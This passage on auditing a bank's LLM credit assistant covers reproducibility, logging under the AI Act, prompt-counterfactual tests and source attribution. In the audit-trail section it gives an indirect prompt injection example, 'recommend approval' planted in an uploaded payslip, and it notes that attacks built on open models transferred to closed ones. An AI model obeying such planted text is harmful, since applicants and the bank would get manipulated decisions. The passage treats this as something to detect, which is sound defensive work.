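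Any of these arrangements could let an auditor replace activations in a closed model. But Casper and colleagues note that providers have strong incentives to limit access unless the law requires it. They also consider designing a comprehensive, flexible and secure interface to be an open research problem. A bank should settle the terms of access before it signs a contract, because the provider has little reason to agree to them once a dispute has started.

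### Studying an open model in place of a closed one

If the provider refuses, the bank could study an open-weight model instead and hope that the findings carry over to the closed one.

Findings about behaviour are easy to check on the closed model. If deleting the employment gap reduces declines in the open model, the bank can delete it in the closed model too and count the declines again. The bank then uses the open model only to choose the experiment, and the evidence comes from the closed one. Casper and colleagues describe similar work on security, in which researchers developed attacks on open models and then used them successfully against GPT-4 and Claude 2. Different models can evidently share weaknesses, but the researchers had to try the attacks on these two to find out whether they did.

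Findings about internals are much harder to transfer. Suppose the bank finds a component in the open model that carries information about the employment gap to the recommendation. This finding explains the closed model only if that model has a component with the same function. Similar behaviour does not establish this, as Barez and colleagues stress. One model might treat the gap as a sign of unstable income, while the other reacts to the word "unemployed". They would agree on most files but could differ on an applicant who had taken a year of parental leave. The bank can compare the two models on files like this. Agreement would make a shared mechanism more likely, but confirming it requires access to the closed model's activations.

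The rest of the system must also match, including the prompt, retrieved passages and settings. A commercial service may also filter its model's inputs or outputs, and an outside user cannot separate the filter's effects from the model's.

### What to store

To repeat a run, the bank needs everything that went into it, exactly as it was at the time:

- the model version and, for a model the bank runs itself, the serving software, the hardware and the numerical format of the weights
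- the system prompt (the bank's standing instructions to the model) and the applicant's file as the model received it
- the full text of the retrieved passages, because a link may lead to different wording after the next policy revision
- every tool call, meaning each request the model made to another program, with the result that came back
- the sampling settings, including the temperature and any random seed
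- the finished memo, with a record of who approved or changed it, when, and what they had in front of them.

The approval has no effect on what the model writes, but without it nobody can show how a recommendation became a decision.

### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

The same input often produces different memos even at a temperature of 0, which should make the output identical every time. Horace He and colleagues sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open-weight Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 for Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). The 1,000 answers included 80 different versions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

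The differences start with rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

Rounding alone would produce the same error every time, so the order of addition must also change, usually because of batching. A server processes requests from several users together, and its software divides up the sums differently depending on how many requests there are. The last digits of the logits therefore depend on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab rejects, for language models, the common explanation that a graphics processor's cores finish in a different order on each run, noting that the same matrix multiplication, repeated on the same data, gives exactly the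 same result.

A tiny rounding difference usually doesn't change the text. If the logits are 2.0 for "decline" and 0.5 for "approve", it cannot reverse their order. But a memo has hundreds of tokens, and at some positions two candidates are nearly tied. If rounding changes which one ranks first, the recommendation may change.

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate test on a smaller model, the fix lengthened a job from 26 seconds to 42. SGLang, a program for serving open models, later added a deterministic mode with an overhead of about 34%, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). *LLM-42* (2026) reports a larger slowdown on a shared server, where a single request that needed determinism forced its whole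 batch through the slower operations and cut throughput by 56%. These slowdowns are easier to accept on a separate server used for investigations than in daily service. Fixing the random seed is no substitute because a seed controls only the sampling, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 conference paper, shows that outputs change with the number and version of the graphics processors, as well as with batching. This especially affects reasoning models, where a small early difference can grow into a different chain of thought.

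*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates the effect of caching. Servers commonly save their intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another request begins with the same text. The experimenters gave models 80 multi-step tasks at temperature 0, one request at a time to rule out effects from batching. Repeated runs matched in every token when this reuse was switched off. When it was on, the output of a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters differed from the uncached run in 37.4% of tasks, and in 82.5% when its weights were compressed from 16 bits to 4. In a separate test on school maths problems, some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable net change in accuracy, so a bank that monitored only average accuracy would miss these changes.

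Caching can also interfere with a causal intervention. If the bank runs the original file and then a version without the employment gap, the server can reuse its results for everything before the edit. The two runs then differ in their use of the cache as well as in the gap. The bank can avoid this by turning off cache reuse. If it cannot, it should at least shuffle the order of the runs so that reuse doesn't consistently affect the same version.

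The amount of variation depends on the model and the task. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), distinct outputs made up about 24% of gpt-4o-mini's runs at temperature 0 and 9% of a small Llama model's. For *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025), researchers asked four models to find the faulty lines in programs, 13 times per program. In 42% to 87% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset, at least two of the 13 answers differed in substance, not just in wording.

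Activations may be steadier than outputs, which helps anyone who wants to intervene on them. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) supports an earlier finding that batch size barely changes the activations a model computes while reading its prompt. For outputs, the bank must compare sets of runs even at temperature 0, unless it has enough control over the server to make the outputs deterministic. The number of runs it needs depends on the size of the effect it wants to detect.

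### Logging duties under the AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must make the system's functioning traceable to a degree appropriate to its purpose, and must help to identify risks and monitor the system in use.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Banks keep these logs as part of the documentation that EU financial services law already requires. Under Article 18, providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. For credit systems, these duties start in December 2027.

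The Act does not explicitly require a credit system to log the prompt, the retrieved text or the output. It specifies minimum log contents only for certain biometric identification systems, whose logs must include the input data that led to a match. A bank could argue that a log with the time, the file number and the word "decline" complies with Article 12, even though nobody could use it to repeat a run. A supervisor could answer that traceability appropriate to lending decisions requires more. The supervisor's argument is stronger, but the text permits both readings.

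Six months is also short for lending, where a complaint may arrive a year after the decision. However, the logs contain personal data, which the GDPR does not let the bank keep longer than it needs to. The bank would have to justify a longer period, for instance by citing the time limit for legal claims.

### Reconstructing what an agent did

Agents use tools such as databases or email as they work through a task. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists inadequate audit trails among the governance failures of such systems because they prevent later investigation.

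Suppose the bank's assistant became an agent that queried a credit bureau itself, and the bureau returned the record of another person with the same name. The memo would recommend declining because of two defaults in that record. This reason would be faithful, since the defaults did produce the recommendation, and an examination of the model's reasoning would find nothing wrong. The error would be in the tool call, and anyone could find it there by comparing the dates of birth.

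Stored inputs can also reveal manipulation. In an indirect prompt injection, someone plants an instruction in text the agent will read, such as "recommend approval" in an uploaded payslip. Syed and colleagues cite a benchmark in which these attacks worked about one time in four against an agent built on GPT-4, a model from 2023. The agent might not mention the planted instruction when it explains its reasoning, but the stored payslip would contain it.

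The record of approvals helps to show whether the loan officer made the decision or only confirmed the model's, which affects whether the GDPR's right to an explanation applies. A log of 40 approvals in ten minutes, with no file opened, would be strong evidence for an applicant arguing that the officer only confirmed the model's decision.

Running the agent again is a poor substitute for these records. The agents in *Same Request, Different Answer* made about ten requests per task, and one changed token in a tool call can alter everything the agent receives afterwards. The credit bureau's data may also have changed. If the bank has stored each tool result, it can experiment on a single step, giving the model exactly the input it received at the time.

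Even a complete trail cannot show how the model weighed its inputs. If every tool worked correctly and the postcode changed the recommendation, the trail would show the postcode but not its influence.

### A finance system that keeps its own trail

*Auditable by Construction* (Lunyakin, 2026) presents a retrieval system for corporate finance that records how it selects each document. The system stores its sources as a graph, in which labelled links connect companies to their filings, filings to pages and pages to passages. For a question about Amazon's net income in 2019, it starts from the company, the concept "net income" and the year, then follows links and scores the passages it reaches. It records the starting points and why they matched, the links it followed, the candidates it rejected and the reason for each rejection. For every selected passage, it also records the path back to the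 page, filing and company.

Lunyakin tested the system on 145 questions about real company reports, using a small Qwen3 model to write the answers. Answers using the graph were no more accurate than those using BM25, a standard keyword search. A strict automatic scorer marked 11.0% of answers correct with the graph, 11.7% with BM25 and 4.1% with no retrieval.

Lunyakin's system cited passages more accurately than BM25, averaging 0.515 against 0.463 on a scale where 1 means that an answer cited exactly the right passages. The difference is statistically reliable, but a reviewer would still find many citations wrong or missing. BM25 took 16.8% of its passages from the wrong company, and its top result for the Amazon question came from a Nike filing. Lunyakin's system took none from the wrong company because it does not let a search cross from one company to another. Lunyakin acknowledges that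 a keyword search could also filter by company, but the evaluation did not include one that did.

The trail showed that the system wrongly selected two passages from 2017 for the 2019 question because it treats the year as one factor in a score, not as a firm requirement. For questions that named a period, about one in five selected passages came from the wrong period.

Running the retrieval a second time gave the same selections for all 145 questions. The keyword searches were just as repeatable, so the graph had no advantage in this respect. The test was also fairly easy, with only 189 pre-selected passages to search. At the last stage, the system counts the eligible passages that narrowly missed selection but does not record why each one was left out. At the bank, one of these could be the policy passage that would have changed the memo. The trail also ends when the model receives the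 passages, so it cannot show whether the model used them. Lunyakin did not measure whether the trail helps reviewers work faster or catch more errors.

### The loan case without the retrieved passages

Suppose the bank has stored everything about the applicant's memo except the text of the two policy passages. If it has archived the old policy and search index, it can first try to recover the passages by repeating the search with the original query. It may be able to check the result against the memo, for example if the memo mentions a debt limit that appears in only one passage.

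If the passages cannot be recovered, the bank can test whether the choice of passages would have mattered. Suppose that six passages in the policy deal with income or employment and that the search would have picked two of them, which makes 15 possible pairs. For each pair, the bank runs the file 1,000 times as submitted and 1,000 times with the employment gap deleted, for a total of 30,000 runs. If deleting the gap lowers the decline rate by 18 to 26 percentage points across all the pairs (invented figures), the bank can say that the gap made "decline" more likely, even though it does not know which pair the assistant received. If the reduction ranges from 0 to 40 points, the bank can say only that the gap may have mattered. Both conclusions assume that the original pair was among the 15.

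The bank can run the same test on the postcode. It can also prove which memo the officer received and what she decided, because it still has those records. But it cannot determine whether the assistant had read an outdated income threshold or a rule meant for business loans, and it cannot tell the applicant which part of its policy the recommendation was based on.

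## Testing which parts of the prompt caused the output

Editing the prompt is the simplest causal intervention, and the bank needs only the stored file and black-box access to do it. The bank could also ask the assistant which parts of the file mattered, but *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes that a self-explanation justifies an output without identifying which inputs influenced it.

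Counterfactual explanations, such as telling an applicant that she would have been approved for a smaller loan, are an established method for conventional credit models. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) extends the method to language models and identifies four obstacles. First, a language model returns a whole document instead of a single score, and it isn't obvious what counts as a different document. Second, the meaning of a prompt depends on how its words are arranged, whereas a credit model can read its input values in any order. Third, the experimenter has to replace whatever she removes from the prompt, and text has no equivalent of setting the number of missed payments to zero. Fourth, a language model may change its answer even when the prompt stays the same.

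### Turning a text into a measurement

Goethals and colleagues pass the open-ended output to a classifier, which decides whether it has a particular characteristic. Once the classifier sorts memos into declines and the rest, the bank can measure what in the file makes the assistant recommend declining, although it still can't measure the broader question of why the assistant wrote a given memo. The classifier can be a program, another model or a person. It receives only the output, so hostile language in the prompt doesn't count as a hostile answer.

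Because the model's output varies between runs, the researchers run each version of the prompt several times and combine the classifier's results into one score. In their example, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, wrote 100 stories from the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog". The stories had negative sentiment on average, but some were positive. Without the word "horrible", the average rose above zero, though a good number of stories were still negative. "Horrible" therefore explains the negative average, but removing it might not be enough to make very negative stories rare.

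The choice of score also depends on what the user cares about. An average works for sentiment, but a company worried about toxic answers wants to know how often they occur, since a few in a hundred may be too many. For the bank, the natural score is the percentage of memos that recommend declining.

Some changes in output don't fit a category chosen in advance. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a test that can detect them. It collects a set of outputs from each version of a prompt and measures how similar they are in meaning, both within the original set and between the two sets. It then shuffles all the outputs into two random groups many times and counts how often chance alone produces a discrepancy as large as the real one. In the paper, telling GPT-4 to answer a healthcare question as a comedian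 produced a detectable shift in its answers, but telling it to answer as a doctor did not. The test needs no classifier, but a significant result does not show what changed. A memo that made the same recommendation in a friendlier tone could also produce one.

If the service returns token probabilities, the bank can also ask about the exact memo the officer read. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores a prompt token by comparing the probability of the response with and without it:

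$$A = \log \frac{P(\text{response} \mid \text{full prompt})}{P(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt without the token})}$$

A large positive score means that the token made this exact text more likely. Removing the gap from the file makes a memo that mentions "a seven-month gap" much less likely, even if the assistant would still recommend declining. The score therefore mixes influence on the wording with influence on the decision.

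### When the classifier makes mistakes

Classifying the bank's memos is fairly easy, but some will be ambiguous, such as "decline unless the applicant finds a guarantor". Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the relation between the true rate $\theta$ and the rate an imperfect classifier reports:

$$\text{reported rate} = (q_1 + q_0 - 1)\,\theta + (1 - q_0)$$

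Here $q_1$ is the share of real declines that the classifier labels as declines, and $q_0$ is the share of other memos that it correctly labels as not declines. If both are the same for the two versions of the file, the last term cancels when the bank subtracts one rate from the other, and the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by $q_1 + q_0 - 1$. With $q_1$ at 90% and $q_0$ at 80%, a true effect of 50 points would be measured as 35. The bank can correct for this by having people label a sample of memos and using those labels to estimate $q_1$ and $q_0$.

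The correction fails if the error rates differ between the versions. Suppose the assistant declines 80% of the time with or without a certain sentence, but writes vaguer memos without it. A classifier that recognises 95% of the original declines and 85% of the vaguer ones, and makes no other mistakes, would report decline rates of 76% and 68%, a false effect of 8 percentage points. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which applying one set of error rates to two models' answers to biology questions led to the confident but wrong conclusion that the better model was worse. The bank should therefore label memos from both versions. With only 200 memos, someone could read them all.

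### Searching for the words responsible

The search algorithm that Goethals and colleagues propose treats the prompt as a list of units, such as words or sentences:

1. Run the original prompt several times and score the outputs. If the score doesn't exceed a chosen threshold, stop, because there is nothing to explain.
2. Replace one unit with underscores, run the edited prompt the same number of times and score it. Do this for every unit in turn.
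3. Record a unit as an explanation if masking it alone brings the score down to the threshold.
4. Among the remaining units, try pairs and then larger groups, starting with those whose members had the lowest scores on their own. When a group succeeds, skip every larger group that contains it.
5. Stop after finding five explanations or after 60 seconds.

Each explanation is meant to be minimal, meaning that masking only part of it would not be enough. A prompt can have several explanations, and the algorithm does not choose between them.

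The number of runs grows quickly when sentences are tested in combination. For a loan file of 40 sentences, with 100 runs per version, testing each sentence alone takes 4,000 runs, and testing all 780 pairs takes another 78,000.

### Three case studies

Goethals and colleagues applied the algorithm to two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and OLMo 2 with 1 billion.

| | Political leaning | Toxicity | Sentiment |
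|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | News headlines, which the models continued as articles | Short openings, some known to provoke toxic text | Long story prompts |
| What the classifier reported | Left, centre or right | Toxic or not | A sentiment score |
| Unit masked | Word | Word | Sentence |
| Runs per version | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Threshold | 5 right-leaning articles in 10 | 5 toxic texts in 100 | An average negative-sentiment score of 0 |

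The political study used headlines that mostly led to right-leaning articles, a direction chosen arbitrarily. Given the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", Llama and OLMo each wrote 8 right-leaning articles out of 10. Masking "RFK" reduced this to 3 for Llama, and masking "Trump" reduced it to 0 for OLMo.

They then listed the 20 words that appeared most often in explanations relative to their frequency in headlines. Among headlines they had not yet analysed, OLMo wrote right-leaning articles 49.8% of the time for the 100 richest in these words, compared with 38.3% for 100 random headlines. This comparison is only observational, because headlines about Netanyahu differ from random headlines in subject as well as wording. Replacing the 20 words with synonyms, such as "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu", lowered the rate from 49.8% to 31.4%.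 This replacement is an intervention, but they did not test the effect of replacing 20 other words.

Toxic output was much rarer. Most of the 1,000 prompts produced none in 100 runs, though the worst produced it 27 times with Llama. To test whether the explanations could help people deliberately provoke bad output, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write new prompts, each based on five words. Prompts based on words from the explanations made OLMo produce toxic text 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.3% for prompts based on words chosen at random from the same toxic prompts. The researchers report no significance test for this difference. Both rates were higher than the 0.6% for the original collection of prompts.

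The sentiment study included a proper control, in which the researchers paraphrased the same number of randomly chosen sentences. Paraphrasing the sentences that the algorithm had identified reduced the average negative sentiment of OLMo's stories from 0.39 to 0.28, while paraphrasing random sentences reduced it to 0.31. Most of the reduction therefore did not depend on which sentences were paraphrased. The comparison somewhat understates the algorithm's contribution, however, because 31.6% of the random choices were also in an explanation.

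A similar control would have helped with the headlines. For "Tesla to lay off more than 10% of workforce, report says", OLMo wrote 8 right-leaning articles in 10. Replacing any one of "to", "off" or "more" with underscores reduced this to 0. It's hard to believe that each of these words caused the political leaning. The underscores may have changed what OLMo wrote, perhaps by making the headline look like a fill-in-the-blank exercise. But Goethals and colleagues cite Mohammadi's finding that seemingly unimportant words can have a disproportionate influence. Adding a blank that hides nothing would help tell these possibilities apart.

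Other explanations may be due to chance. A headline that produces right-leaning articles 80% of the time will still produce 5 or fewer in 10 runs about 3% of the time. If ten words that have no effect are masked one after another, there is a 28% chance that at least one will pass the test. One toxicity prompt started at 6 toxic texts in 100, just above the threshold of 5. If its true rate was 6%, running it again unchanged would pass 44% of the time. Chance cannot explain a fall from 8 in 10 to 0, but the results near the threshold are weak. Goethals and colleagues call their explanations correct, which is too strong for those results.

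### Choosing what to change

A single word is the most precise unit, but removing one can reverse the meaning of a sentence. If the bank masks "no" in "no missed payments", it tests how the assistant reacts to a damaged statement about missed payments. A whole sentence is more likely to make sense on its own, but it may contain several facts. Deleting "She was out of work for seven months while caring for her father" removes both the gap in her employment and the reason for it, and the reason may have helped her.

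Testing whole documents or sections takes fewer runs because there are fewer of them. *Learning from Prompt itself* (2026) describes a compromise for instructions to a model. The method splits the instructions at headings, list items and similar boundaries, then uses a model to merge fragments and divide long clauses. The bank could test whole sections of the file first, then individual sentences in the sections that matter. This saves runs, but it can miss a fact that appears in two sections, because removing either section leaves the other copy in place.

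The choice of replacement matters as much as the choice of unit. If the bank deletes the sentence about the gap but leaves the dates of the applicant's jobs, the assistant can still work out that seven months are missing and may treat the omission as suspicious. If the bank masks the sentence, the assistant can see that something has been hidden. A realistic substitute avoids both problems. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a method that masks words and then fills the spaces with new ones. But a substitute always adds information. "She was out of work for one month" tests the effect of a shorter gap, while "She has worked continuously since 2016" tests the effect of having no gap. And when a model writes the substitute, it may change more than intended, as could have happened in the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues.

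The choice also depends on what the bank wants to know. Removing the postcode shows whether the assistant uses it on this file. To find out whether the assistant treats neighbourhoods differently, the bank would have to replace the postcode with ones from other areas. If the bank tries two reasonable replacements and gets very different results, it should report both.

Testing one part of the prompt at a time can hide a cause. If the file contains both the applicant's postcode and the name of her local branch, the assistant can infer where she lives from either one. Deleting only one might then have no effect, even if deleting both has a large effect. Effects measured separately can also add up to more than 100%. If the assistant declines only when the file shows both a low income and an employment gap, changing either one removes the whole effect, so the bank cannot present the two results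 as shares of responsibility.

### How many runs the loan case needs

Suppose the bank's original prompt produces 82 declines in 100 runs. When the bank deletes the employment gap, including the dates that reveal it, the number falls to 31. When it restores the gap and deletes only the postcode, the number is 79. These figures are invented and replace those in earlier examples.

The observed difference for the gap is 51 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval indicates how far chance could have moved it. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, set out the standard formula for two independent samples, which for percentages becomes

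$$(p_1 - p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two decline rates and $n$ is the number of runs per version. For the gap, this gives

$$0.51 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{100} + \frac{0.31 \times 0.69}{100}} = 0.51 \pm 0.118$$

The interval runs from about 39 to 63 points. For the postcode, the same calculation gives 3 ± 11 points, or about −8 to 14.

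The formula is approximate and tends to give intervals that are too narrow when there are few runs. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the corresponding 95% intervals for a single rate contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 observations. They recommend Wilson's method, among others. Combining Wilson intervals for the two rates gives 38 to 61 points for the gap and still −8 to 14 for the postcode, so the conclusions do not change.

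The bank can be confident that deleting the gap makes "decline" much less likely on this file. The memo, which cited only low income, left out a major influence. Income may also have mattered, since the assistant still declined 31 times without the gap, but the bank would have to change the income to test that.

The postcode result is consistent with the postcode having no effect and also with it adding 14 declines in every 100, so it does not show that the postcode is harmless. Rauba and colleagues likewise note that a non-significant result from their own test means only that the test detected no shift.

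Suppose the bank wants to detect a fall from 82% to 77%, which could matter a great deal across thousands of applicants. It wants an 80% chance of getting a significant result if the effect is real. This probability is called the power of the test. The estimate has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. The required number of runs is therefore

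$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.82 \times 0.18 + 0.77 \times 0.23)}{(0.82 - 0.77)^2} \approx 1{,}020$$

The bank needs about 1,000 runs of each version. With 100, it would detect the effect only about one time in seven. Detecting an effect half as large would take roughly four times as many runs.

Showing that an effect is negligible takes even more runs. The bank must first decide what counts as negligible, say 2 points either way. If the true effect is zero, the bank needs about 2,800 runs per version just to get an interval that narrow. The result would still apply only to this file. If the assistant already declines an applicant nearly every time, the postcode can't raise the decline rate much, so the bank should also test borderline applications.

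Testing many parts of the file raises the risk of a false alarm. If the bank tests 20 sentences that have no effect, each at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear significant. Rauba and colleagues suggest the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each sentence is then tested at the 0.25% level, and detecting the 5-point fall takes about 1,900 runs per version. The bank could use fewer runs by testing every sentence with a few runs, then retesting the most promising ones with fresh runs.

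Rauba and colleagues also make control edits that shouldn't matter, such as changing a patient's name in a medical prompt. The bank could reformat a date in the loan file. If that lowered declines by 20 points, the effect of deleting the gap might not come entirely from the gap.

### Whether the explanation survives small edits

An auditor may also want to know whether a typing error in the file would change the bank's explanation. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, a study from the business software company Workday, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this on text classification. They removed each word of a text in turn, and the explanation was the word whose removal most reduced the model's confidence in its original answer. Then they edited the text slightly and repeated the procedure. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the explanation changed.

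They used film reviews and news stories, with edits that included typing errors, deleted or reordered words, synonyms, and translation into German and back. Two of the six models were BERT and RoBERTa, older models with little more than 100 million parameters that companies often use for classification. The others were Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Across 64,800 cases, the average flip rates were:

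| Model | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| BERT | 47.5% |
| RoBERTa | 46.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 14.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 15.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 8.3% |

Flip rates depended heavily on the type of edit. Deleting words gave flip rates of 83.4% for the older models and 19.8% for the newer ones, while synonyms and back-translation gave 2% to 3% for both. The older models' explanations changed even though their answers almost always stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues report that auditors of HR and financial compliance systems objected when correcting a typo changed the reason given for a risk flag. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the newer models' design from that of their size, because those models are also at least 50 times larger.

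Based on these results, they recommend 70-billion-parameter models for audit and compliance work, at an estimated 636 times the cost of BERT. They also claim that the EU AI Act requires explanations of high-risk systems to be consistent, but Article 86 does not mention consistency.

The larger problem is that a stable explanation can be wrong. If the bank's assistant gives low income as its reason in all 100 memos, the stated reason has a flip rate of zero, yet deleting the employment gap still removes most of the declines. Zhang and colleagues warn in their limitations against treating stability as a sign of faithfulness, so it is odd that they rank models for audit by stability. Their word-removal scores at least measure a real effect on the model, unlike a stated reason. But a faithful explanation has to change if an edit deletes the word that drove the decision.

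Some of the stability may also come from how the method breaks ties. When several words have equal scores, it picks the leftmost one. If a model is so confident that removing any single word makes no measurable difference, every word ties, and the first word of the text becomes the explanation both before and after the edit, which would count as perfect stability. The paper does not report how often ties occurred, and checking only the cases where the answer stayed the same does not rule out this effect.

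A stability check still helps the bank test its own finding. The bank could correct a typo in the file, reorder two paragraphs and delete the gap again. If the effect fell from 51 points to 5, the bank would have to add a qualification when telling the applicant that the gap made the difference: this depended on how someone had typed her file.

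## Testing which retrieved documents the answer depended on

Before the bank's assistant writes a memo, a search program picks the two passages of the lending policy that best match the applicant's file and adds them to the prompt alongside the file. This technique, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), lets a model use documents that were not in its training data. The model can also cite them, for example by writing "[1]" after a sentence.

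The bank can test the passages as it tested the sentences of the file, by removing them and running the assistant again. But the results are harder to interpret. Documents collected for a single query tend to overlap, according to *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), so removing one may leave the same information in the prompt. The model may also have learned a passage's content during training, in which case it could give the same answer without the passage.

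### Support and cause

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sources that support a statement from sources that caused the model to write it. A source can do one without the other. Suppose the policy counts an employment gap of more than six months against an applicant unless she was caring for a relative. If the assistant overlooks the exception and writes that the policy rules out the loan, the policy passage caused that statement but does not support it.

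In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) describe a model that answers from its training data that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cites a retrieved document that happens to agree. They call this post-rationalisation. The citation is correct because the document supports the statement, but it is not faithful, which by their definition also requires the document to have had a causal effect on the statement. The answer looks the same either way, so reading it does not reveal whether the citation is faithful.

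Researchers usually score citations only by whether the cited passage supports the answer. In *C2-Cite*, for example, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained models to cite better and reported citation quality 5.8% above the best earlier method. They measured quality with an entailment model, a program that judges whether one text follows from another. The improvement helps readers who check sources, but it does not show whether the cited passages produced the answers.

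### Removing one passage at a time

The simplest causal test is leave-one-out, which removes each source in turn. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, give the score of source $s_i$ as

$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\})$$

where $R$ is the response the model has already written, $Q$ is the question and $C$ is the full set of sources. This is the same comparison of probabilities as for single prompt tokens, applied to whole sources.

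The model only has to compute the probability of the existing text. This takes one forward pass (one trip through the layers) for the full prompt and one for each source removed, so $n$ sources need $n + 1$ passes. A bank whose provider does not return these probabilities would have to generate new memos with each source removed in turn and count the declines.

With hundreds of sentences to test, even forward passes become expensive. Liu and colleagues combine several shortcuts:

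- Caching the part of the prompt before the removed source should halve the work and in practice made it 1.6 times faster.
- Grouping tests whole paragraphs before single sentences, as the bank could do with its file. On questions about Wikipedia pages, a paragraph's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.
- A smaller model from the same family can stand in for the large one. Scores from Llama models with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters had correlations of 0.94 and 0.88 with those from a 70-billion-parameter model.
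- Pruning uses the small model to discard unimportant sources, then scores the rest with the large one.

Together, these techniques made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster in some settings. For an audit, pruning is better than relying on the small model alone, because the final scores come from the model that wrote the memo. But grouping and pruning can both miss a rule that appears in two paragraphs, because each copy may score close to zero on its own.

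### Removing random combinations

The method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose, also called ContextCite, removes many sources at once. For each trial, it keeps or drops every source at random and computes the probability of the original response. It then fits a linear model to the results:

$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)} \approx b + w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_n v_n$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if source $i$ stayed in the prompt and 0 if not, $f(v)$ is the probability of the original response given that combination of sources, and $b$ is a constant. The weight $w_i$ is the score of source $i$. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets many weights to exactly zero. This suits the task because a response usually depends on only a few sources.

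Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 to 256 trials per response, each requiring one forward pass. In one example, 32 trials were enough for a prompt of 98 sentences, while leave-one-out would need 99 passes. The method can also score a single statement, such as the sentence that recommends declining, instead of the whole memo.

The scores were evaluated in two ways. The first removes the highest-scoring sources and measures how far the log-probability of the response drops. The second, the linear datamodeling score, measures how well the scores predict the response's probability when only some sources are kept. It adds up the scores of the sources kept in each of several new random combinations, then computes the rank correlation between these totals and the actual probabilities.

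ContextCite with 32 trials matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights and text similarity measures on three datasets and two small models. It also ranked a planted instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time in tests of two types of prompt injection. The bank could use it to find an instruction hidden in an uploaded payslip.

### Two passages with the same rule

Suppose one of the bank's two passages comes from the lending manual and the other from a guide for branch staff. Both say that an employment gap of more than six months counts against an applicant. The bank runs the file 100 times with each combination (invented figures):

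| Passages in the prompt | Declines in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Manual and guide | 82 |
| Manual only | 80 |
| Guide only | 81 |
| Neither | 40 |

Measured in declines, the manual's leave-one-out score is 82 − 81 = 1 point and the guide's is 82 − 80 = 2 points. Removing both passages halves the declines, so someone who saw only these scores would wrongly conclude that the policy hardly mattered. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure in teams of AI agents, where removing an agent has no effect if an identical copy can do its work.

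The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains of cooperation, deals with this by averaging a source's effect over every order in which the sources could be added:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[F(S \cup \{i\}) - F(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ sources, $S$ is a set of sources that excludes source $i$, and $F(S)$ is the result with only the sources in $S$, here the number of declines. Two passages can be added in only two orders. If the bank adds the manual first, declines rise from 40 to 80. If it adds the manual after the guide, they rise from 81 to 82. The manual's Shapley value is the average of 40 and 1, or 20.5 declines. The guide's is the average of 41 and 2, or 21.5.

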